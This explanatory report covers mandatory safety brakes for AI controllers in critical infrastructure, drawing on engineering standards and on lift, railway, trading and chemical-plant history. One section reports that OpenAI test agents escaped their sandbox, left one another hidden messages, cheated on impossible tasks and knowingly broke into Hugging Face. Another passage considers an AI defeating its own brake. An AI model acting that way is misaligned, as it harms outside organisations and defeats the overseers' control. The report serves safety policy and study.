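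These warnings are good evidence that attacks have become faster and more frequent, but weaker evidence of danger to physical equipment. An attack on a critical infrastructure organisation may reach only its office systems. For example, an intruder in a power company's billing system can steal data without being able to cut off the electricity. In its annual review, the NCSC counted 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, 80 of them nationally significant, and judged that criminals or states will probably use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The review also found that infrastructure operators' own use of AI gives attackers more to target, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

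A safety brake helps with the problem in that last finding. If intruders took over the chlorine system, or fed it false readings, staff could disconnect it and return to a fixed dose. But if they attacked the pump's controller directly, disconnecting the AI would achieve nothing. They might also attack the brake. The American agencies list Siemens's safety controllers among the targets, and warn that someone with access to a plant's controllers could manipulate its emergency shutdown systems. A brake on the same network as the pumps is exposed to the same intruder. Most of the protection has to come from ordinary security, such as taking controllers off the internet, and from staff who can run the plant by hand.

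### When an AI system exceeds its task

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models had weaker safeguards than its public products, and each agent ran in an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, without being told to, agents found ways to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's.

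Two staff members from the independent evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

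Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents reasoned that the attack was probably unauthorised but went ahead anyway.

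OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp the significance. They rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and that agents also got into other outside systems.

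The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and wound down the next day, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Agents kept moving through OpenAI's own networks until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI connected the two break-ins on 20 July and later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

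METR's account is independent but limited. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that it calls often unreliable. OpenAI is the only source for the later break-in at the company itself. Still, similar failures elsewhere make it hard to dismiss the case as a one-off. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks that summer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

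The evidence about infrastructure is indirect, because Hugging Face hosts AI models and doesn't run pumps or power lines. But OpenAI's agents chose targets for their expected usefulness to a task, and they got into Hugging Face partly by finding previously unknown flaws. Many industrial controllers would be easier to break into.

If agents like these had reached a waterworks, staff could have cut the outside connection, run the pumps by hand and kept the town's water safe, while the agents carried on in the developer's data centre and tried another target. Hugging Face was in a similar position. It closed the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the affected machines, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but it could not stop the agents themselves. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the incident when they introduced their kill-switch bill on 23 July.

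MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that in August the NCSC advised organisations using agents to limit what the agents can reach, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down. OpenAI was able to shut the agents down throughout, but began to do so eleven days after they had rebuilt their message board.

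## How does a safety brake work?

A safety brake measures a physical process and takes control of the equipment away from the AI when a reading crosses a set limit. Refineries and oil platforms have had similar devices for decades, so most of the engineering already exists. The harder task is to leave the equipment in a safe condition and have a person or a simpler machine run it from there.

### Microsoft's four steps

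Microsoft proposed four steps for governments, starting with defining which AI systems need brakes. It offered four criteria for discussion: the system makes decisions or takes actions that affect large networks, it processes or directs physical inputs and outputs, it operates at least partly on its own, and it could cause large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

Microsoft seems to mean that a system must meet all four criteria. An AI controller that balances a regional power grid clearly does. The chlorine system at a small waterworks might not, because a town's pipes are probably not a large-scale network, even though the wrong dose could make the whole town ill. Legislators who copied the list would have to decide how much harm counts as "large-scale", and Microsoft suggested no threshold.

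The second step would require developers to build brakes, at more than one level, into any AI that controls critical infrastructure. Under Microsoft's principle, the system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and must be able to disengage if it misbehaves. A safety engineer would not leave this detection to the AI, because if a dirty sensor gives the AI a wrong chlorine reading, the AI will probably misjudge whether the dose it sets is safe.

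Third, operators would test and monitor the system where they intend to use it, in regular contact with their regulator and with the company that runs the AI's computers. Microsoft wants it to be "provable" that people can stay in control at all times. Nobody can yet prove much about how a large trained model will behave in every situation, so the designs described below rely on a small, simple device beside the model, about which engineers can prove a good deal.

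The last step requires the AI to run in a licensed facility, whose operator provides a second layer of protection. This requirement best suits AI that runs in a data centre. But CISA notes that some industrial controllers run small trained models on the device, and it advises operators to ask whether a supplier's AI can work on site without a constant internet connection. A utility might then need a licence for a device in its own pump house, and if the same staff run the plant and the computer, the second layer isn't very separate from the first.

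### Sensor, logic and actuator

The closest existing equivalent to a safety brake is a safety instrumented system. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a text for engineering students in Norway, divides such a system into three parts. Sensors and push buttons supply information, a logic solver determines the response, and actuators such as valves, motors and circuit breakers carry it out.

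Suppose the pressure in a gas tank is rising. At a first limit, the operators get an alarm. If the pressure reaches a second, higher limit, the logic solver cuts the signal to a small electric valve, which closes the main shutdown valve. Engineers say the system has tripped.

A brake for the chlorine system could follow the same pattern. The utility would install a second chlorine sensor downstream of the pump, and a simple circuit would compare its readings with the highest and lowest safe levels. If a reading fell outside that range, a switch would disconnect the AI's signal and leave the pump at a fixed dose.

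The utility needs the second sensor because a brake that shares the AI's sensor is also exposed to that sensor's errors. According to Lundteigen, an independent safety system must have its own sensors, logic and actuators, so that a fault elsewhere can't stop it from working. Engineers do compromise on this. For example, two shutdown systems on an oil platform may share a large valve if each has its own small valve to operate it. This is practical, but both systems fail if the large valve sticks.

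Norway's rules for offshore platforms also require that control room staff be able to bring the platform to a safe condition manually, without relying on any programmable part of the emergency shutdown system. Companies provide a separate panel of buttons for this. A waterworks could do the same with a button wired straight to the pump's power supply or its fixed-dose setting, which would still work if an intruder or a faulty model controlled every computer on site.

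A brake also has to stay safe when its own parts fail. A shutdown valve can have a spring that closes it when the power fails. A sensor that detects an internal fault can send an impossible reading, so that the logic solver does not rely on that sensor. Engineers call this fail-safe design, and the drawback is that some minor faults stop a plant that was running well.

Needless stops are expensive and tempt staff to switch the brake off, but careful design can reduce them. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a British refinery project where engineers simulated the loss of the water spray that cools steam. They found that a trip with two limits and a time delay would let the ordinary controls correct milder faults first, without making the safety system less reliable.

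Some equipment cannot have a separate brake. Lundteigen explains that a failure of normal operation in railway signalling can immediately make the line unsafe, so engineers build the whole control system to the standard of a safety system. An AI controlling such equipment would have to meet the same standard. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires, which is a good reason not to give them this kind of control for now.

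### A simple controller in reserve

A safety brake can hand control to a simpler controller instead of stopping the equipment. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture, and they first used it to try out new controllers on equipment where a mistake could be dangerous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that can keep the equipment safe, and a monitor that switches control between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

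The simple controller can be very basic. Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, has a backup that only rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). At the waterworks, the backup could use an old-fashioned formula and add a fixed amount of chlorine to every litre. It would waste some chlorine when the water is clean, but any competent engineer could check it.

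This meets much of Microsoft's demand for proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which draws on discussions at a research meeting in Shonan, Japan, describes the purpose of this design as limiting what the AI may do, without trying to verify the AI itself. The AI keeps control only while the conditions that make its behaviour safe hold. The utility therefore has to show that its formula is safe and that the monitor will switch to it in time, but it does not have to verify the AI's inner workings.

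Deciding when to switch is the hardest part of the design. If the monitor waits too long, even the backup can't recover, because chlorine already in the pipes will reach people's taps whatever the pump does next. If it switches at the first odd reading, the AI will rarely do the job the utility bought it for.

One kind of safety brake uses a monitor that looks ahead. Before a self-driving car carries out a command, the monitor calculates where the command could take the car over the next few moments, and switches to a backup controller if the car might hit something. The calculation in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* assumes that other cars keep the same speed and direction, though real drivers often change both. A monitor at a waterworks would need similar assumptions about the river, and it would be least reliable in the kind of storm that also causes the AI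 to make mistakes.

Engineers disagree about how thoroughly to check the monitor, the switch and the backup that surround an AI controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* distinguishes two approaches. One verifies all three parts very thoroughly, so that engineers can certify an AI controller that could not be certified on its own. The other makes no assumptions about whether the backup is safe. For a public water supply, the thorough approach seems right, because an unchecked backup might fail in an emergency.

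### How fast must a brake be?

A brake has to act before the harm occurs. Engineers call the time it has the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* gives the definition from the international standard IEC 61508, which runs from the moment something fails to the moment the hazardous event happens if no safety function acts. Detection, decision and action must together take less time than that. IEC 61508 and its version for process plants, IEC 61511, both require it, according to IET's *SIF Response Time Calculations* (2026). (An SIF, or safety instrumented function, is one job that a safety system does, such as closing a particular valve.)

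Nobody may know exactly when the failure began, so Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts the clock when the reading crosses the trip limit. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start theirs at the alarm limit and make a first estimate by division:

time available = (dangerous value − limit) ÷ rate of change

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chlorine system's brake trips at 3 milligrams per litre, the water becomes dangerous at 9, and the AI's worst command raises the level by half a milligram per litre every minute. The level must rise by 6 milligrams per litre after the brake trips to become dangerous, which gives the brake 12 minutes to work. If the sensor needs three minutes to register the change, the circuit one second and the pump ten seconds, the brake finishes in a little over three minutes, which is fast enough.

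A human operator would fail the same test, because they have to notice the alarm, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Akintoye and Harrow cite an industry guideline that recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for this when safety depends on the response. Many operators would be quicker, but a designer has to plan for a tired one at three in the morning with a dozen other alarms sounding. Only 12 minutes are available, so the brake must be automatic.

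A fault in a real plant can leave less time to respond than people expect. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in part of a chemical plant. In one, they cut off a refrigerant supply, and the gas leaving a compressor heated up from its normal 62°C, past an alarm at 80°C, to the equipment's limit of 120°C. In another, they blocked a pipe at the top of a column, and in the third, they let the liquid at the bottom of the column run out. All three faults left far less than 20 minutes to respond, so they concluded that an alarm that relies on a person to respond could not count as a layer of protection against any of them.

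Power grids can fail much faster. On 28 April 2025, generators in southern Spain with a combined output of 2.2 gigawatts disconnected within 20 seconds, and the blackout followed seconds later, according to EPRI (2025). Digital Substation puts the whole cascade at about 90 seconds. Investigators traced the blackout to problems such as poor voltage control and did not blame AI. If an AI controller started a similar cascade, operators would barely have time to read the first alarms, so requiring that a person be able to intervene would do little good unless automatic protection acted first.

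The timing rule is also a reason to keep the brake near the equipment it controls. CISA warns that cloud connections can add delay and that AI may miss the strict timing some equipment needs. A waterworks with 12 minutes to spare can tolerate a slow connection, but a grid brake that waits for a distant data centre could use up much of its available time.

Brakes slow down with age, too, as valves stick and dirt builds up on sensors. Many engineers therefore want a new brake to respond in less than half the process safety time. Dearden calculates that this margin allows the response to slow by about 7% a year, compounded, for ten years. At that rate the three-minute chlorine brake would take about six minutes after a decade, which would still be fast enough. Dearden calls the rule somewhat arbitrary, since an electrical switch hardly slows while a valve in dirty water may slow a lot. Operators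 should at least time the brake whenever they test it, because a brake that still works may have become too slow.

### How often would a brake fail?

Every safety brake fails sometimes. IEC 61508 grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, and for equipment that rarely has to act, the level depends on how often the function fails when needed. Lundteigen puts level 1 between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100. Each further level is ten times as reliable, up to a limit of 1 in 100,000 for level 4. Process plants mostly use levels 1 and 2 and rely on several layers of protection, whereas railway signalling needs level 4 because it has no other layers.

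Suppose an AI controller gives one dangerous command a year, and its brake fails 1 time in 100. On average, one command every 100 years gets past the brake and causes an accident. If the utility adds even a second, independent layer that fails 1 time in 10, accidents fall by 90%, to one every 1,000 years.

This works only if the layers fail independently. If 5% of the first layer's failures also disable the second, perhaps because both use the same power supply, then for every 100 failures of the first layer, the second fails in those 5 and, by chance, in a tenth of the other 95. Both layers therefore fail together 14.5 times instead of 10, or one accident per 690 years. If half of the first layer's failures also disable the second, there is an accident about every 180 years, and the second layer adds very little protection.

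A brake that looks adequate at one waterworks may be inadequate for a country. If fifty utilities had the same equipment and each received one dangerous command a year, together they would have fifty times as many accidents as a single utility.

| Protection | Average years between accidents, one utility | Average years between accidents, fifty utilities |
|---|---|---|
| One brake | 100 | 2 |
| Two fully independent layers | 1,000 | 20 |
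| Two layers, 5% of failures shared | 690 | 14 |
| Two layers, 50% of failures shared | 180 | under 4 |

Engineers call the shared fraction the common cause factor, and NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, teaches students to treat it as an extra component whose failure defeats all the others. The 5% and 50% here are illustrations. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives factors for real equipment from operating experience. Two layers can fail in one accident. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a tank overflowed and exploded after both its level sensor and its independent safety switch had failed (Akintoye and Harrow).

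The rate of one dangerous command a year is also an assumption, and an operator would have to replace it with evidence. The trial run beside the existing controller would give a first estimate. But a few months without a dangerous command couldn't show that the AI makes such an error only once in ten years, and the operator would have to start counting again after each update to the model.

Microsoft's second layer, at the licensed data centre, would have the advantage of sharing few parts with a brake at the plant. But the data centre's staff can't see the chlorine level, so they would probably learn of a problem only from the utility. If the utility's one working sensor were wrong, neither layer would act. The staff's intervention could also range from disconnecting a single chip to closing a whole data centre, as Feldgoise and colleagues point out, and a broad one would cut off other customers.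 A mechanical limit on how much the pump can deliver might be a better second layer, since it doesn't depend on a sensor or a call from the utility.

All these figures hold only if the AI leaves its brake alone, and a more capable AI might find a way to defeat it. Microsoft said in 2023 that outside experts had tested GPT-4 and Claude and found neither capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down, although it also called for more research. Those models are now far behind the frontier, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026, so the old result gives little reassurance. It is better for a brake to rely on separate wiring and a simple mechanism than on the AI's limitations.

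Testing keeps the failure rate down, because many dangerous faults don't show while a plant runs normally. In Lundteigen's description of a pressure sensor test, technicians close a valve to isolate the sensor from the process, and the control room blocks the trip so that the plant won't stop. The technicians then raise the pressure on the sensor to the limit and check that the logic solver reacts. While the trip is blocked, the plant lacks that protection, so operators need a substitute and a time limit. At the waterworks, the utility could take the AI off the pump during the test.

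### Why can't operators just switch everything off?

For an oil platform, the safe state is usually a shutdown, because fires and leaks can spread quickly. For other equipment, a shutdown may be the worst choice. Lundteigen's examples include nuclear plants, which must keep their cooling water flowing; aircraft, which must keep flying until they reach an airport; and some chemical plants, which must finish a reaction before they can safely stop. Even a safety device can do harm if it activates when it isn't needed, as when an airbag goes off during normal driving.

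A power grid belongs in the same category as the aircraft. It has to match supply and demand at every moment, and hospitals, traffic lights and water pumps depend on it. It is also hard to restart, because most power stations need outside electricity to start. After the April 2025 blackout, engineers in Spain and Portugal had to begin with the few stations that can start alone, a procedure called a black start, and build small islands of working grid around them. Some of the first attempts failed and several lines tripped again, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal restored its transmission network at 00:22 the next morning, about 12 hours after the failure, and Spain restored its network at 04:00, after about 16 hours.

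Protective devices contributed to that blackout. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describes fast rises in voltage and a cascade of generators disconnecting. Power Peak Digest reports that protection systems triggered some of the early disconnections. A generator that disconnects when the voltage is too high may avoid damage, but if many do it at once, they can bring down the grid. A country that required a brake on every AI controller without checking how the brakes would act together could create the same problem.

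On a grid, a brake should normally block the AI's commands while keeping the power on. Conventional software could take over, or the equipment could hold its last safe setting until an operator changes it. Holding a setting works only for a while, because electricity demand keeps changing.

A water utility has more time to respond, since its tanks and reservoirs can maintain supply for some hours. But if the pumps stop for long, the pressure drops, dirty groundwater can leak into the pipes and fire hydrants run dry. Stopping only the chlorine pump would leave the water untreated. Keeping the chlorine dose fixed is safer than either, but the dose may be too low if a storm muddies the river, so staff would then have to test the water by hand and adjust the pump.

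A fallback can therefore have several stages: the formula first, then a dose that staff set from the control room, then a person at the pump with a test kit. CISA advises operators to write into their emergency procedures how to bypass or replace the AI. Going back to ordinary automation also requires keeping the old equipment. If a utility scraps its previous controller to save on maintenance, its brake may have nothing to switch to.

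### Can people take over again?

Most fallbacks eventually depend on people, and automation makes it harder for those people to stay ready. In a 1983 essay about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over the routine work that kept operators in practice, then returns control to them when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is hardest. CISA gives a similar warning about AI but offers no measurements.

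The better measurements come from aviation and driving. In 2014 Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues reported on sixteen airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A water operator might remember how to set the pump but be slow to work out which sensor is accurate.

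Reaction times also vary widely. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton tested 26 drivers in a simulator, asking them to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds, and they took longer when they had been reading. With a range this wide, an average would be a poor basis for a brake's design. Diagnosing a fault in a treatment plant is also much harder than taking hold of a steering wheel.

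Some evidence from infrastructure is encouraging. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. They had equipment that worked without the computers, and they knew how to use it. But the attack was on ordinary control systems, so it can't show how staff would cope after years of leaving decisions to an AI.

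Good measurements of operators taking over from AI in waterworks or grid control rooms are hard to find, but utilities could produce them. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including voltage readings and their own senses. It also suggests keeping staff involved in decisions so that they stay in practice. A regulator could also have each utility disconnect its AI once a year, at an hour the night shift doesn't know in advance, and record how long the staff take to get the plant running safely without it.

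## Have mandatory brakes worked in other industries?

Mandatory brakes have worked well against narrow hazards that a machine can detect, such as a train running past a red signal. They have done little about dangers outside their legal definition, and owners have often installed them late, set them badly or left them switched off. This record matters because Microsoft's argument for AI safety brakes relies heavily on analogies with lifts, trains, school buses and household circuit breakers. Financial trading, which is not one of those examples, is a closer match because the brake has to stop software.

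### Lifts

In Microsoft's account, people thought lifts were too dangerous until 1854, when Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own lift in front of a crowd in New York and a new safety brake caught the car. The demonstration reassured the public and made it possible for cities to build taller buildings.

Lee Gray, an architectural historian, confirms the stunt in Elevator World's *Elisha Otis' "Improved Elevator"*. That May, a newspaper reported that Otis rode up and down on a platform and occasionally cut the rope. The rope's tension held back a set of catches. If the rope broke, a stiff spring pushed the catches into toothed rails on either side, so nobody had to notice the failure or decide what to do.

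Gray concludes in Elevator World's *Elisha Otis at Crystal Palace, Part 2* that Otis's demonstration was not a turning point. A British inventor had designed a very similar device for mines in 1807, and Gray found no published account of Otis installing a passenger lift in the years after the demonstration. An engineer with a rival device complained in 1859 that brakes of this type often failed. For example, friction on a broken rope could hold back the catches until the platform was falling fast enough to destroy them.

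Legal requirements came decades later. Chicago created the post of lift inspector in 1879, but the ordinance covered shafts and doors and didn't require anyone to examine the brakes, according to Elevator World's *Elevator Maintenance and Inspection*. Prussia's 1899 rules were stricter. Inspectors had to test each safety device with the car fully loaded and descending at top speed, and the grips had to catch the car before it fell 25 centimetres. The United States had no national rule requiring particular safety devices before the 1920s, according to Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics*. The model code that engineers published in 1921 called for quarterly inspections of passenger lifts, including their brakes, but it was binding only where a state or city adopted it.

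By then, falling cars caused few of the deaths. *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks* (Oakes and Dickinson, 1921), a study for the US Bureau of Standards, used coroners' reports on 721 people who died in Manhattan lift accidents between 1907 and 1918. Of these, 292 fell down the shaft, and a moving car crushed 335 against a sill or door frame. The other 94 died from all other causes, including broken cables and falling cars. Otis's invention may deserve some credit for that low number, but a law that required only brakes would not have prevented most of the deaths. Oakes and Dickinson estimated that good interlocks, which keep the car from moving while a door is open and keep the door locked while the car is elsewhere, might prevent 73.8% of fatal accidents. Interlocks were also cheap to maintain, and many in Philadelphia had worked for 15 years or more with repairs costing no more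 than a dollar per landing.

Maintenance made a large difference. In busy buildings with their own lift mechanics, 98% of the devices worked, while busy buildings without regular maintenance had the worst results. Operators also defeated the interlocks. Each lift needed an emergency release so that a faulty door contact couldn't trap people in a fire. On 43 lifts in uptown Manhattan, 29% of landings were unprotected because someone had left the release on when nothing was wrong, and another 26% were unprotected because of breakdowns. Oakes and Dickinson recommended a release that works only while the operator holds it down. An AI brake will need a bypass for testing, and the same design would stop staff from leaving the bypass on for months.

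Some safety devices caused new accidents. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (2019) describes gates that covered only the lower half of a shaft opening. They kept workers from jumping onto moving platforms, but some workers leaned over the gate to look for the lift, and the descending lift hit them.

### Railways

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Investigators believed the driver had been texting. Within five weeks the United States had a law requiring positive train control (PTC) on main lines that carry passengers or the most poisonous chemicals.

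Positive train control (PTC) continuously calculates the distance a train needs to stop, based on its speed, its weight, and the slope and curves of the track. If the train is about to break a speed limit or enter track it has no permission to use, PTC warns the driver, then brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time. The driver can't cancel the braking, and the train must come to a full stop before the brakes release, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026).

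The law set a deadline of the end of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* describes the trouble railways had with testing, finding radio frequencies in cities and making different companies' software work together. Congress gave railways until 2018, and up to two years more if they had already installed the equipment. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, that PTC was running on all 57,536 required route miles.

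People died because of the delay. Federal investigators said in 2018 that PTC could have prevented 22 of the accidents they had examined since the law passed, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In one of them, an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles per hour, more than twice the limit, and eight passengers died.

The mandate to install positive train control (PTC) was poor value as a way of saving lives. The railways spent roughly $15 billion on it, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. In 2009 the regulator had estimated that maintenance would cost another $850 million a year, while the accidents PTC prevented would save $90 million a year. By those figures, running the system costs more than nine times what it saves, even before counting installation. Commuter railways estimated the cost of running PTC in 2022 at a median of about 4% of their operating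 budgets, and as much as 12%, according to a later GAO report. Trespassing and level crossings account for about 95% of American rail deaths, and PTC does not prevent those deaths.

An AI brake could be better value than a train brake, because a long blackout or a poisoned water supply would harm far more people than most train crashes, and because few AI controllers are in place yet, so few would need a brake added later. The equipment for one locomotive cost about $55,000, which adds little to the price of a new $2 million locomotive but is a large expense for a small railway running used locomotives worth $75,000. A government that expects to require brakes should therefore say so before utilities buy their AI systems.

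Railways also found a way to reduce the track the mandate covered. It covered some lines only because they carried poisonous chemicals, so companies could send the chemicals by other routes. The regulator's 2012 rules let railways drop about 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles. A utility could similarly avoid a brake mandate by relabelling its AI controller as an adviser and telling an operator to approve every command.

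There is less evidence on how many crashes PTC has prevented. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* credits it with helping to reduce the most catastrophic kinds of accident since late 2020. The overall accident rate has fallen 31% since 2005, but that period includes 15 years before the system was complete. The regulator is collecting better evidence. Railways must now report on PTC's performance every quarter, and a 2021 Federal Railroad Administration rule made them describe its safety benefits as well as its failures. An AI brake law should require the same reports, because otherwise the public would hear only about brakes that failed or stopped a plant needlessly.

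PTC also cannot prevent some collisions. In March 2024, a Norfolk Southern freight train in Pennsylvania passed a signal requiring its driver to go slowly and be ready to stop. PTC was enforcing the train's maximum speed, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, but the train still hit a stationary one. Less than a minute later, a third train hit the derailed cars. Progressive Railroading (2025) reported that the investigators mainly blamed the driver but also cited the fact that current PTC systems cannot prevent such collisions.

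Other countries' train controls have failed in more basic ways. After a fatal derailment in Japan in 2005, an audit found that the brakes on many curves were set to trigger at a speed too high to prevent a derailment. In Spain, 79 passengers died on a speeding train in 2013. The train's operator had turned off the control system on some locomotives because the system didn't work properly.

### Financial trading

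The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a market-access rule in November 2010 that requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls. These check each order before it reaches the market and block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must control these checks itself, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify them every year.

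The rule was in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to install new software on one of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that turned it on. The old function kept sending orders because it no longer detected that earlier ones had gone through. In response to 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades, leaving Knight with billions of dollars in unintended stock positions.

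Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these trades accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff looked for the cause while the system was still running. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which set off the old function on those servers too.

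The SEC fined Knight $12 million. A working limit would have stopped the trading at a tiny fraction of the loss, so Knight's failure is a stronger argument for testing brakes than against having them. A regulator who had asked Knight to show the limit blocking an order would have found the problem in minutes. Knight also had no clear instructions for such an emergency. Lift and train brakes act before anyone has worked out what is wrong, but Knight's engineers tried to diagnose the fault first, and their mistaken diagnosis made things worse.

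Since January 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, on every exchange, and to know which algorithm and trader are responsible for each order. But cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, so a firm that stops late still owns whatever its software bought.

Britain kept these rules after leaving the European Union. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up window had listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading them. British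 regulators fined the firm £61.6 million. It is hard to know how many worse accidents such controls have prevented, or at what cost, because blocked orders seldom become public and trading firms would need many of the same controls anyway to protect their own money.

China's circuit breaker shows that a brake can make an emergency worse. From January 2016, a 5% move in an index of large companies stopped share trading nationwide for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. Both limits tripped on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. They tripped again on 7 January, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

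Its explanation was a "magnet effect", in which investors hurried to sell before prices reached a limit and trading stopped, pushing prices to the limit faster. Hui Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the breaker wasn't the only cause, but its two limits were very close together. American exchanges pause at a fall of 7% and again at 13%. In March 2020, prices there reached the 7% limit on four days but never the 13% limit.

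On a power grid, other companies' controllers can react to a trip limit, unlike a river at a waterworks. They might quickly draw or shed power before a brake acts, so engineers should set the limits far enough apart for the system to settle.

### Process plants

Since 1992, American law has required plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to inspect and test their emergency shutdown systems. These systems act often enough for engineers to measure their reliability, but a reliable device isn't enough to prevent accidents. The British safety regulator's *Out of Control* studied 34 accidents and near misses involving control and safety systems. It traced 44% of them mainly to a poor specification, meaning that the requirements were wrong before anyone built the system, and another 20% to changes made after the system entered service. The sample is small and leaves out the many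 times a system worked. Still, the risk from later changes is relevant to AI, because a supplier may update a model several times a year.

In 2017, hackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to install their own program, later known as Triton. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the attack. If the program had worked as intended, the hackers could have disabled the plant's protection and then caused an accident. Each controller had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but staff had left the keys in the position that allowed it. The US government later blamed a Russian state research institute for the attack.

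### Which conditions hold for AI controllers?

A brake is most likely to work if the equipment has a known safe state and a measurable signal shows when to act. The brake should be independent of the system it stops, operators should test it regularly, and someone must have the authority and a reason to use it.

Many AI controllers have a safe state. A waterworks can return to a fixed chlorine dose, which is nearly as simple as stopping a lift. Disconnecting the AI from a power grid is more like halting a trading firm's algorithm, because the operator is left with whatever the AI has already done to the network. An operator that can't say what the safe state is for a piece of equipment shouldn't connect an AI controller to it.

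A brake's trigger is easy to measure when the danger shows up in a physical reading such as pressure, voltage or chlorine, but much harder when harm builds up through decisions that look reasonable. An AI that schedules maintenance might postpone small repairs for two years without crossing any limit, until several pumps fail in the same month. A brake would not prevent this, just as Otis's elevator brake did not protect people who fell down the shaft. Regulators should therefore study how AI controllers fail before deciding that a brake is the main remedy.

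An operator can make the brake independent by giving it its own sensor and wiring. But operators will be tempted to buy the AI, the monitor and the brake as one software package from one supplier, because that is cheaper. A flaw in the package, or an intruder who gets into it, could disable all three, and the Saudi attack shows that capable hackers will target the safety system itself.

Operators can test an AI brake as easily as any other safety device, but the AI controller changes more than a lift or a locomotive does. A brake that disconnects the AI in a January test may have the wrong limits or timing for the model the supplier installs in March, so each significant update needs a new test. The small waterworks is again the most likely to struggle because, like the busy building without a lift mechanic, it would use the equipment all day with nobody assigned to maintain it.

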